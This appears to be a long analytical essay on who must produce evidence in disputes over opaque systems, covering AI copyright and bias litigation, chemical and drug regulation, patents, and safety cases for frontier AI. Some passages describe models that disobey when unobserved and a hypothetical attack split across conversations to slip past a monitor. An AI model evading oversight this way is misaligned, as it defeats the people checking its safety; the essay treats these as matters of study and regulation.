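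OpenAI left the publishers' lawyers to search its training data themselves, on two virtual machines it provided. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and results on one machine disappeared. The lawyers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the system. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names and folders, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace where their articles had gone. OpenAI also objected to answering nearly 500 million separate requests to admit facts. The two sides eventually agreed on searches for web addresses and six-word sequences, which can miss paraphrased articles.

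In November 2024, almost a year into the case, the publishers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving its output logs. OpenAI argued that keeping them all would conflict with privacy laws and its commitments to users. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered it to keep every log it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The parties replaced this duty with a narrower one from late September. In December 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. The parties were still gathering evidence in spring 2026, and no court had decided whether OpenAI had infringed the publishers' copyright.

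A sample like this can settle some questions without exposing every user's conversations. If the logs are a random sample and one conversation in a million reproduces an article, the sample should contain about 20 examples. If the rate is one in 100 million, the chance of finding at least one is about 18 percent. The sample can't include logs that OpenAI deleted before the order, and those might have shown what ChatGPT did before the Times sued.

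Discovery can also expose an incomplete disclosure by accident, but this may happen too late to affect the main decision. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. A company witness testified that Meta had found no evidence of what it had downloaded, but Meta later produced a former employee's download logs. Cen and colleagues, citing the plaintiffs' court filings, say that Meta had also failed to search databases recording internal approvals of its data sources. The plaintiffs learned of these databases only because a document Meta produced linked to them. The judge allowed further discovery in November 2025, but he had already ruled for Meta on fair use in June, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown harm to the market for their books.

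In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. When his lawyers asked for data from bias evaluations, Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", and that no such data existed. Yet Workday stated in its own fact sheet that it had tested the tool statistically for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted Workday's answer without further inquiry. Workday also claimed privilege over audits that its lawyers had directed. If courts accept such arguments, a company may be safer in litigation if it avoids testing or puts its lawyers in charge of the tests.

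### Why companies resist

Perlin told the California court that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years developing TrueAllele, and that a competitor with the source code could easily copy it. Protective orders reduce this risk but don't remove it, because experts can't forget what they have read. But Cybergenetics's proposed terms were unusually strict. The New Jersey court pointed out that a model order for patent cases in northern California lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic fine.

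Privacy can be a stronger objection because it protects people outside the dispute. Someone who told ChatGPT about an illness has no stake in a newspaper's copyright claim and no practical way to object when a court orders OpenAI to keep the conversation. Using anonymised samples of conversations helps protect users, but people can identify themselves in what they write.

Companies also object to speculative requests, and courts have good reason to take that objection seriously. Without some threshold, a claimant could sue first and look for wrongdoing afterwards, and a defendant might settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of discovery. The California court required more than a possibility that the code would be useful. Cybergenetics had offered to run TrueAllele on data the defence chose, which could have revealed some errors without anyone reading the code.

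However, the party complaining about the cost of producing evidence often controls that cost. Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of benefit fraud, and for almost two years no human was involved in the decisions. When people sued, the state agency proposed to produce their records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the page. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that a single database query could extract the same information. The judge would not let the agency treat the most burdensome method as the baseline.

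The best evidence about MiDAS came from a public auditor, who reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud. No individual claimant could have found this pattern, because each saw only one piece of it. The auditor, acting as an inquisitorial overseer, found it by using access to all the records, but only after the program had been making these decisions on its own.

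### Seven kinds of access

Cen and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of access, but parties often fight over a single item, such as source code, as though the claimant must have either that or nothing. The table applies the seven kinds to the hospitals' case.

| Access to | What it includes | How the hospitals could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Weights, internal activity or answers to queries | Try the attack themselves |
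| Data | Training data and test questions | See whether the developer trained the model to refuse such attacks |
| Documentation | Records of design choices and internal knowledge | Learn that the fortieth test took place |
| Logs | Records of the system in use | Check whether users have tried the attack |
| Expertise | People who understand how to test the system | Think of spreading the request over several conversations |
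| Compute | Processing power | Repeat the attack often enough to measure the failure rate |
| Infrastructure | Tools for running and analysing tests | Automate the conversations |

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. In one of their examples, a publisher wants to query models released before it published an article. If those models can't reproduce the article and similar newer ones can, the newer ones probably learned it from a copy. If the developer has retired the older models, it could let the publisher search the training data instead.

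Substitute evidence has to address the same question as the evidence it replaces. Workday offered training data for part of its system, but that data would not show which applicants the software had rejected. In a lawsuit by Houston teachers over a program that scored their performance, an expert saw some of the source code but could not reproduce the scores, because each score depended on data about everyone else. When Goyal and colleagues tried to detect a developer's false responses, extra responses could not make up for limited access to the model.

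The hospitals' choice would likewise depend on their claim. If they wanted to prove that the safeguards fail, permission to query the model might be as useful as the log. To prove that the developer knew about the failure before release, they would need the log or another internal record.

### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test for disputes over access based on this idea. The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

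The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if

(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access) / (risk of baseline access).

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the company's possible loss, adjusted for its likelihood. A claimant who asks only for the baseline always passes.

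Suppose, using invented figures, that letting the hospitals query the model has a benefit of $2 million and a risk of $100,000. The baseline ratio is then 20. Disclosing the log of the fortieth test would save them the $300,000 cost of recreating the test, with a 0.1 percent risk of exposing a secret worth $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000, so the ratio is 30 and the request passes. Disclosing the model's weights might have a benefit of $100 million but a risk of $20 million. That ratio is only 5, so the request fails.

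If a request passes, the company may still propose an alternative, such as a neutral expert or a secure computer, as long as it is equally useful for proving the claim and does not lower the ratio. A company that cares most about secrecy could accept an adverse inference instead of giving access.

The test would make judges consider alternatives before refusing access, and it would stop companies from relying on secrecy alone to withhold evidence. But the first step can recreate the catch-22, because a judge who doesn't know what the log contains can't be sure whether it would prove the hospitals' claim. In Cen and colleagues' examples, a claimant passes this step with a recognised legal claim and some initial evidence. That is a sensible way to apply the step, but it is looser than the step's wording.

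The second step relies on estimates that mostly come from the developer. If the developer persuaded the judge that disclosing the log carried a 1 percent risk instead of 0.1 percent, the ratio would fall from 30 to 3 and the request would fail. Replacement cost is also an awkward measure of benefit, because a log can be expensive to recreate but of little use as evidence.

### Making the withholding party lose

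Another approach is to let a party keep its secret but decide the point against it. The Houston judge reasoned that if a public agency used secret algorithms in ways incompatible with due process, the court should overturn the policy without forcing the company to reveal its secrets. The school district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The trial judge in *Chubbs* had applied similar logic by excluding the TrueAllele results.

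Exclusion works when the party with the secret wants to use the system's output as evidence. It does nothing against a company like Workday, which would be happy to keep its bias tests out of court. A claimant against such a company needs a *presumption*, a rule that treats a fact as true unless the other side disproves it. American judges can already tell a jury to draw an adverse inference when a party has destroyed evidence. They can also let a claimant rely on the circumstances of an accident when the defendant is better placed to explain it, under an older doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*.

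The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive includes such a presumption. The directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely.

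This eases the catch-22, because plausibility is easier to show than necessity. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for losses such as injury, property damage and lost data. A patient hurt in an attack on a hospital might be able to use it, but the hospital could not, nor could a newspaper with a copyright claim.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have applied to claims that a defendant was at fault, and would have covered more kinds of harm. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of the duty of care if the defendant refused. A job applicant rejected by a biased program might have benefited. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

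A presumption protects the claimant better than it deters concealment. If the fortieth log would prove that the model is defective, the developer loses on that point whether it discloses the log or withholds it. It may well prefer to withhold it so that other claimants can't use it. Pickett's lawyers could use reviewers' findings about FST only because a court had made New York City hand over the code in a case against Kevin Johnson. If the city had been able to accept an adverse inference instead, Johnson might have been just as well off, but Pickett would have had much less evidence to show the judge.

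The presumption also applies only if somebody notices that the company has disobeyed the order. A developer told to disclose all its safety tests could hand over thirty-nine and say it had no others. The claimant would then need a lucky find, like the link in Meta's documents, to show that one was missing.

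## Regulatory submissions for chemicals, drugs and patents

When a company asks a regulator for permission to sell a product, there may be no opponent who suspects that evidence is missing, as a claimant in a lawsuit would. Lawmakers have changed the rules for these one-sided submissions several times, often while the products and companies stayed much the same, so comparing the results can suggest what effect each rule has. People who want governments to license AI models often cite drug and chemical regulation as precedents.

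### When the agency had to show the risk

The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could control dangerous chemicals. The U.S. Code requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The law-firm article *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that, under the original act, the company could go ahead after those 90 days if the EPA did not object. The company did not have to generate any new safety data for its notice.

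The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2005 that these reviews gave only "limited assurance" of finding risks before a chemical went on sale. With so little test data, EPA staff estimated many hazards from computer models and from what they knew about similar molecules, according to a U.S. Senate report. They could still demand tests or refuse permission. Toxic-Free Future, which campaigns for stricter rules, acknowledges in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* that the EPA blocked or restricted new chemicals every year, though it let most of them through. An official who had noticed no problem by day 90 had in effect approved the chemical.

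For the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market, the EPA had to demonstrate that a chemical posed certain risks before it could require companies to supply data on those risks, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*. The agency faced the same catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe for claimants in lawsuits. By 2006, GAO reported, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979, or about 0.3 percent.

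The EPA restricted even fewer chemicals. In 2009, GAO counted five existing chemicals that the agency had regulated as unreasonable risks since 1976. The history of asbestos suggests that the count was not low simply because few chemicals are dangerous. The EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known human carcinogen, but a federal appeals court threw the rule out two years later for lack of "substantial evidence". The EPA thus had trouble with both burdens, since it could rarely get data and could not persuade the court on asbestos even with plenty of it.

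The EPA also asked companies to volunteer test data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. By 2006, the industry had not agreed to supply data on more than 200 high-volume chemicals. A sceptical buyer in Milgrom's model would assume the worst about those chemicals. The EPA could not regulate on that assumption, because the law required it to establish an unreasonable risk, and a company's refusal to volunteer data does not establish one.

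### A new default without a new list of tests

Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, the EPA must make an affirmative finding on the safety of a new chemical before anyone may sell it. If the agency makes no finding, the chemical stays off the market. But Toxic-Free Future points out that the amendment still set no minimum amount of information for companies to submit. For new chemicals, Congress therefore changed the default rule much more than the burden of production.

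GAO found that the EPA typically met its deadline for reviewing new chemicals less than 10 percent of the time, based on reviews completed between 2017 and 2022. The old default would have let those chemicals onto the market when the deadline passed, but under the new one companies had to wait for the EPA to finish, even if their chemicals were harmless.

The comparison is fairly clean because the agency and the kind of product stayed the same. It suggests who bears the burden of a slow overseer under each default. But the EPA might have worked faster if every missed deadline had put an unexamined chemical on sale. The amendment also gave the agency other new duties, and GAO blamed the delays partly on trouble recruiting and training staff. The deadline figures don't show how many dangerous chemicals the new default stopped, because nobody knows which of the delayed chemicals would have caused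 harm.

### No data, no market

European lawmakers moved the burden of production to manufacturers and importers. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), better known as REACH, is headed "No data, no market". With some exceptions, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration file, or dossier, must contain all the relevant safety information the company has and, at a minimum, certain listed items, with more items required at higher tonnages.

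ECHA then has three weeks to check that every required item is present. The regulation expressly excludes from this check any assessment of "the quality or the adequacy" of the data. A company can't put its product on the market without submitting the required items, but once it has submitted them, it may start production if it hears nothing within the three weeks.

A clerk could do this three-week check reliably if companies had to file the result for every item. But REACH also lets a company explain why it need not do a test, or argue that results for a similar substance will serve, a method called *read-across*. These exceptions are reasonable because they are meant to avoid unnecessary experiments on animals. But a clerk can't tell a sound scientific argument from a weak one, and nobody involved in the check is responsible for doing so.

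The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) examined what companies had filed, starting with 1,814 dossiers for substances made or imported in amounts of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. According to the German Environment Agency's *Chemicals Regulation REACH*, 58 percent failed at least one of seven requirements, and 27 percent failed two or more. Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, then checked the reasons companies gave for omitting data and the substitutes they offered. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, did the same for smaller tonnages. Both studies scored each dossier separately on eight subjects, such as effects on reproduction and breakdown in the environment. The averages below for the larger tonnages come from BfR.

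| | 1,000 tonnes a year or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dossiers screened | 1,814 | 2,053, with 500 checked further |
| Entries that met the requirements | About a third | 45% |
| Deficient entries | About a third | 24% |
| Entries the researchers could not settle | About a third | 31% |
| Deficient entries, by subject | 12% to 61% | 9% to 46% |

For substances registered at smaller tonnages, only 12 percent of entries relied on an accepted standard test of the substance itself. More than half relied on a waiver or a substitute. Many of these were legitimate, and 61 percent of the read-across arguments, which use data from a similar substance, passed the researchers' check. Others failed because the company had not adequately justified them or had relied on a poor study of the similar substance.

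The researchers also compared the material in the key studies from the large-tonnage dossiers with the substance the company was registering. The two did not match in 28 percent of cases, excluding studies that companies had labelled as read-across. Some companies may have intended a read-across argument and forgotten to say so, but an official who checked only that a study was present would have accepted the mismatched studies regardless.

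BfR warns against concluding that all the dossiers in question are incomplete, and its researchers say that their method is not comparable with ECHA's official checks. They mostly looked at whether a justification met the formal rules, without judging the science behind it. They also left many entries unsettled, so the share of deficient entries in the smaller tonnages could be anywhere from 24 percent, if all the unsettled ones were sound, to 55 percent, if all were faulty. They could not settle 76 percent of entries on reproductive toxicity, where mistakes could be especially serious.

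ECHA does examine quality, but later and only in some dossiers. In roughly its first decade, it checked 1,780 dossiers and found a majority deficient on at least one subject. In 2016 it made 183 new checks, which led to 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). The 2016 figures probably overstate the problem among dossiers generally, because ECHA must prioritise certain kinds of dossier for checking. BfR's random sample of 500 gives a better estimate of how common the gaps are.

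Most companies supplied the missing information once ECHA asked. Of the 1,442 evaluations ECHA had concluded, 1,235 (86 percent) ended with compliant information, which suggests that many companies could have filed it at the start.

It is easy to see why a company might wait. Suppose a study costs *C*, the agency finds its absence with probability *p*, and the company then has to pay for the study and a penalty *F*. Leaving the study out stops being profitable only when *p*(*C* + *F*) is at least *C*, which means

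*F* ≥ *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the agency checks 5 percent of dossiers and always finds the gap, the penalty has to be 19 times the cost of the study. If it checks 20 percent, four times is enough. If the agency only requests the missing study, the penalty *F* is zero, and a company that cares only about cost gains by waiting unless the agency checks every dossier.

The legal minimum was 5 percent until 2020, when the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020), which cites the German research, raised it to 20 percent. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach that share for substances of 100 tonnes a year or more, and has until the end of 2027 for smaller amounts. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* summarises the agency's latest figures, from June 2026, which show that ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers in five years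 and issued 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 further items of information. These figures don't give a new deficiency rate, because a single decision can apply to several companies' registrations.

Competitors are also unlikely to check the data. REACH makes companies that register the same substance submit most of their safety data together, through a lead company. This avoids repeating animal tests, but it means the firms best able to spot a weak study usually depend on it themselves. A company that disagrees with the lead company's choice of data may file separately, but it must explain why and will probably have to pay for its own data.

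The three-week rule seems likely to stay for now. According to a June 2026 note from the Council of the EU, the Commission has dropped its planned legislative revision of REACH for its current term.

REACH has produced far more evidence than the original TSCA did. Even a dossier with two gaps contains data that the EPA would have had to force companies to produce. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the burden of production, though, because the two systems also differ in their agencies, courts, industries and periods. The available measures also differ, since GAO counted chemicals that the EPA had made companies test, while BfR counted faults in files that companies had already submitted. The American system had no such files to inspect.

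### The same drug trials, seen twice

Congress changed the default for drugs much earlier. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The drug stayed off the market because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the safety data inadequate. Each time, the company had to resubmit, which restarted the 60 days. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

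Later that year, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. A company that lacks this evidence loses, whereas in the asbestos case the EPA lost because it lacked what was also called "substantial evidence."

The FDA now learns of many trials before anyone knows their results. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA its plan, including the outcome it will measure. When it applies for approval, it must report its trials whether they succeeded or failed, and FDA statisticians can reanalyse the data according to the original plan. Medical journal editors, by contrast, see the manuscripts that researchers choose to send, so they wouldn't notice the absence of a trial they had never heard of.

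Turner and colleagues used this difference to measure what journal readers were missing (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008). They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from FDA reviews and looked for each one in the medical literature.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
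| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA considered 51 percent of the trials positive, but 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive. The drugs looked 32 percent more effective on average in the published reports than in the FDA's data, and the exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs.

The table shows both kinds of bad disclosure. The 22 missing trials are omissions. The 11 disappointing trials reported as positive are closer to deception, since some authors had emphasised a different outcome from the planned one or analysed the patients differently. A journal reader could not easily detect either without the FDA's copy of the plan.

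The companies and trials were the same in both places, so it matters a great deal whether the reader knows what the full set should contain. Turner and colleagues could not determine why the trials went unpublished. Companies may have held them back, or editors may have rejected dull results. The study also does not test whether the FDA made better decisions with its fuller information. It covered only drugs the FDA had approved, and the agency can approve a drug based on two convincing trials even if others fail.

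Knowing about the failures should still affect how much weight those two successes get. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking beneficial in any one trial. If the company runs two trials, the chance that both succeed is about 1 in 1,600. If it runs ten, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 40. The FDA can tell these situations apart, but a doctor who sees only the two positive articles can't.

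Public registers now give outsiders some of the FDA's advantage. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, and to post the results there, generally within a year of completion.

Trial reporting shows signs of improvement. When Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis for four newer antidepressants, they found 30 trials, of which the FDA considered half positive. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 others, compared with three of 36 in the original study. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded heart-disease trials. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant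 benefit, compared with two of 25 published later. Registration became standard for these trials at about that time, which left researchers less freedom to choose a flattering outcome after the trial. Better treatment of the comparison groups could also explain part of the fall, because a new drug has more difficulty improving on good existing care.

However, a register helps only if someone uses it. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41 percent of 4,209 trials. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the researchers' original plans. They found misreported outcomes in 58 and wrote to the journals about each one. The editors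 published 23 of the letters. Anyone could have made the comparison, but the editors, who were best placed to insist on corrections, were often unreceptive.

### Patent examiners who run out of time

American patent law puts the burden of producing evidence on the overseer, the patent examiner. An applicant is "entitled to a patent unless" the invention fails a legal test, such as being new or not obvious. The examiner must therefore find *prior art*, meaning earlier patents, articles or products that show the invention fails. Applicants have to disclose relevant prior art they know about but don't have to search for it. *Applicant and Examiner Citations in U.S. Patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) found that examiners supplied 63 percent of the prior art cited in the average patent.

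An examiner who searches badly will therefore tend to grant the patent. Somebody still has to approve the application, so this differs slightly from a release-by-default rule. But approving it ends the examiner's work, whereas an examiner who rejects it must write out reasons and will probably have to answer the applicant's reply. A determined applicant can keep the argument going for years.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) measured how review time affects patent grants in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they gain seniority. An examiner promoted from near the bottom of the pay scale to the top of the ordinary grades gets about half as much time for the same kind of application. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions to avoid simply comparing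 strict examiners with lenient ones.

After promotions that reduced their review time, examiners cited less prior art, made fewer of the most time-consuming objections, and granted more patents. Experience might also make examiners more confident about granting patents, but the researchers controlled for it, and the change came at promotion rather than gradually. The researchers also found evidence that the additional patents were below average in quality.

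This comparison comes closest in this section to varying only the overseer's attention, because the law, the burden of proof and often the examiner stay the same. A promotion may still change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work. The study also can't show what inattention would do under the opposite burden. If applicants had to prove that nobody had described their invention before, a hurried examiner might reject too many good applications.

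Lemley (2001) argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that hurried review makes economic sense. Examiners spent an average of 18 hours on each application, spread over two or three years. But at most about 2 percent of patents ever led to a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2 percent went to trial. Most of the rest never had any value. On this view, it is cheaper to let courts examine the few patents that matter than to pay for a careful search on all of them.

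The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *k* be the cost of extra review per application, *b* the chance that it stops a bad patent, *m* the chance that such a patent would ever matter and *h* the harm if it did. Extra review is worthwhile if

*b* × *m* × *h* > *k*.

With invented figures of *b* = 5 percent, *m* = 2 percent and *h* = $1 million, extra review is worth $1,000 per application, so it would be wasteful if it cost $2,000. If 5 percent of bad patents mattered instead of 2 percent, the review would be worth $2,500, which is more than it cost.

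Frakes and Wasserman (2019) disagreed with Lemley, replacing some of his assumptions with measurements in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. They estimated that doubling examiners' time would cost about $660 million a year and save about $904 million in legal and application costs. Their estimate depends on how many lawsuits better examination would prevent, which is harder to measure than how many patents it would stop.

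Lemley's argument is also weaker where mistakes are harder to undo. A court can cancel a bad patent, and the harm until then is mostly financial. But no court can undo an exposure to asbestos or an attack on a hospital, so *h* may be very large and the few cases that matter may be discovered too late.

### Letting rivals correct the patent office

Others must catch the errors that patent examiners miss, and a company accused of infringement has a strong reason to look for them. Allison and Lemley (1998) found in *Empirical Evidence on the Validity of Litigated Patents* that courts had invalidated 46 percent of the patents whose validity they finally decided. The proportion among all patents could be very different, because the parties settle most disputes and tend to keep litigating when the outcome is uncertain.

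The burden reverses once the Patent Office has granted a patent. A challenger in court must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that the patent is invalid, even when relying on a document the examiner never saw. Since 2012, challengers have had a cheaper option called *inter partes review*, in which judges at the Patent Office reconsider the patent and the challenger needs to show only that invalidity is more likely than not. But the office can decline to hear a challenge, and in 2025 it began turning away many more for reasons other than their merits.

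Rivals may also have too little incentive to challenge a patent. One company pays for the case, but if it wins, all its competitors may use the invention. The patent owner can offer the challenger a cheap licence or a share of the profits to drop the case, and the challenger may gain more by accepting than by proving the patent invalid. Drug companies have paid makers of generic medicines to settle challenges and delay their products, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can violate competition law.

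Still, a rival who does want to fight a patent can usually find prior art without the patent owner's cooperation, because it tends to be something that was already public, such as a journal article or an old product. The hospitals can't do the same with the log of the fortieth test, which exists only on the developer's servers. A later challenge can therefore make up for a hurried patent examiner, but a regulator who misses a private test result can't count on anyone else being able to find it.

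## Safety cases and disclosure laws for frontier AI developers

Outsiders can seldom see a developer's private test results, so some AI researchers want to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show regulators that they are keeping certain risks below set limits. The opposite approach relies on outside evaluators to look for danger and treats a model as safe if they find none, so developers benefit from gaps in the testing.

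### Evidence instead of proof

A literal duty to prove safety might amount to a ban, since nobody knows what would count as proof. It might instead hold back a careful developer while a careless one goes ahead. Critics of the FDA similarly complain that its caution has kept safe and effective medicines from patients.

Wasil and colleagues ask for evidence that meets a threshold rather than certainty. Regulators would list the harms they want to prevent and decide how unlikely each must be. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a disaster involving AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. Regulators would also have to specify a period, since a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 1 in 270 per year. American nuclear regulators specify one when they require evidence that a reactor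 design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

A developer can't show that a risk is this small by testing alone. If testers make 100 random attempts at misuse and all fail, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of such attempts would succeed. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attempts they made.

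Wasil and colleagues therefore also ask for evidence about the model's internal workings, its training, and company practices such as security and emergency planning. In one test they suggest, the developer might receive 100 models that all give the same answers. Some of them would disobey instructions if they inferred that the evaluator was not paying attention. The developer would have to identify these by examining the models' internal workings.

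### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases back to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI in six steps. The developer describes the whole system it wants to release, including any monitoring software and human reviewers. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model's weights. It then divides the system into parts, argues that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself, and considers what the parts could do together.

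Clymer and colleagues illustrate the arguments that a model is safe by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (an *inability* argument), in jail (*control*) or honest (*trustworthiness*), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (*deference*). Inability arguments are the most practical, but they stop working as models improve. To make one, testers prompt the model to do the dangerous task and also train it on examples, in case it has an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

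For hacking, this kind of argument may already be out of reach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The developer in the hospital example would therefore probably have to argue that its controls work. With invented figures, part of its safety case might look like this:

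| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help attacking a hospital get a useful answer without the developer noticing |
| Argument | A request succeeds only if the model answers it and a separate monitor misses the answer |
| Evidence | In tests, the model answered 2 percent of such requests, and the monitor missed 3 percent of the harmful answers |

If the two safeguards fail independently, 6 in 10,000 requests (0.02 × 0.03) get through, which is within the limit. The fortieth test, which had a 31 percent failure rate, undermines this argument. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time might miss 90 percent of the resulting answers, and about 28 percent of requests would then get through.

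Even without the fortieth log, a careful reader could see two assumptions to question in this safety case, which a plain list of thirty-nine passes would not reveal. The argument assumes that no single trick defeats both safeguards and that the testers tried the tactics criminals would use. Clymer and colleagues say a developer must argue that its *red team*, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. They expect this to be difficult because no red team thinks of everything.

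### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct, in a bay with no system for putting out fires. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the aircraft's safety case had not prevented the accident.

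Regulations required safety cases for British military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, carried out the first two phases of its safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds, according to Haddon-Cave's speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

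According to the review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified" when it handed over its work. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the crucial meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

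BAE Systems misled its customer at the meetings, but the ministry and QinetiQ could have found the open hazards in the file, unlike the fortieth test. The second reviewer added no protection because it did not read the reports either.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. When a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody considered what this meant for the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The engineers and crews at the fleet's base knew the aircraft best and had the most to lose, but they did not help write the case, and few knew it existed. The fleet kept flying while the case was unfinished, so an unresolved hazard did not delay anyone.

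In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings in the safety review and apologised. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Hindsight makes such judgements easier, but BAE Systems had already listed H73 as a hazard.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices, auditors checked the process instead of the substance, and the documents gave reasons why equipment was safe but not why it might be unsafe. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod case to the hygiene plan of a butcher whose shop caused an outbreak. Environmental health officers failed to notice that the plan gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat.

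### A second team to argue the other side

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", but recommended calling them *risk cases* so that readers would stop assuming the aircraft were safe. He also recommended that the regulator or the armed forces write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short. This would have moved the burden of production from the contractor to the government.

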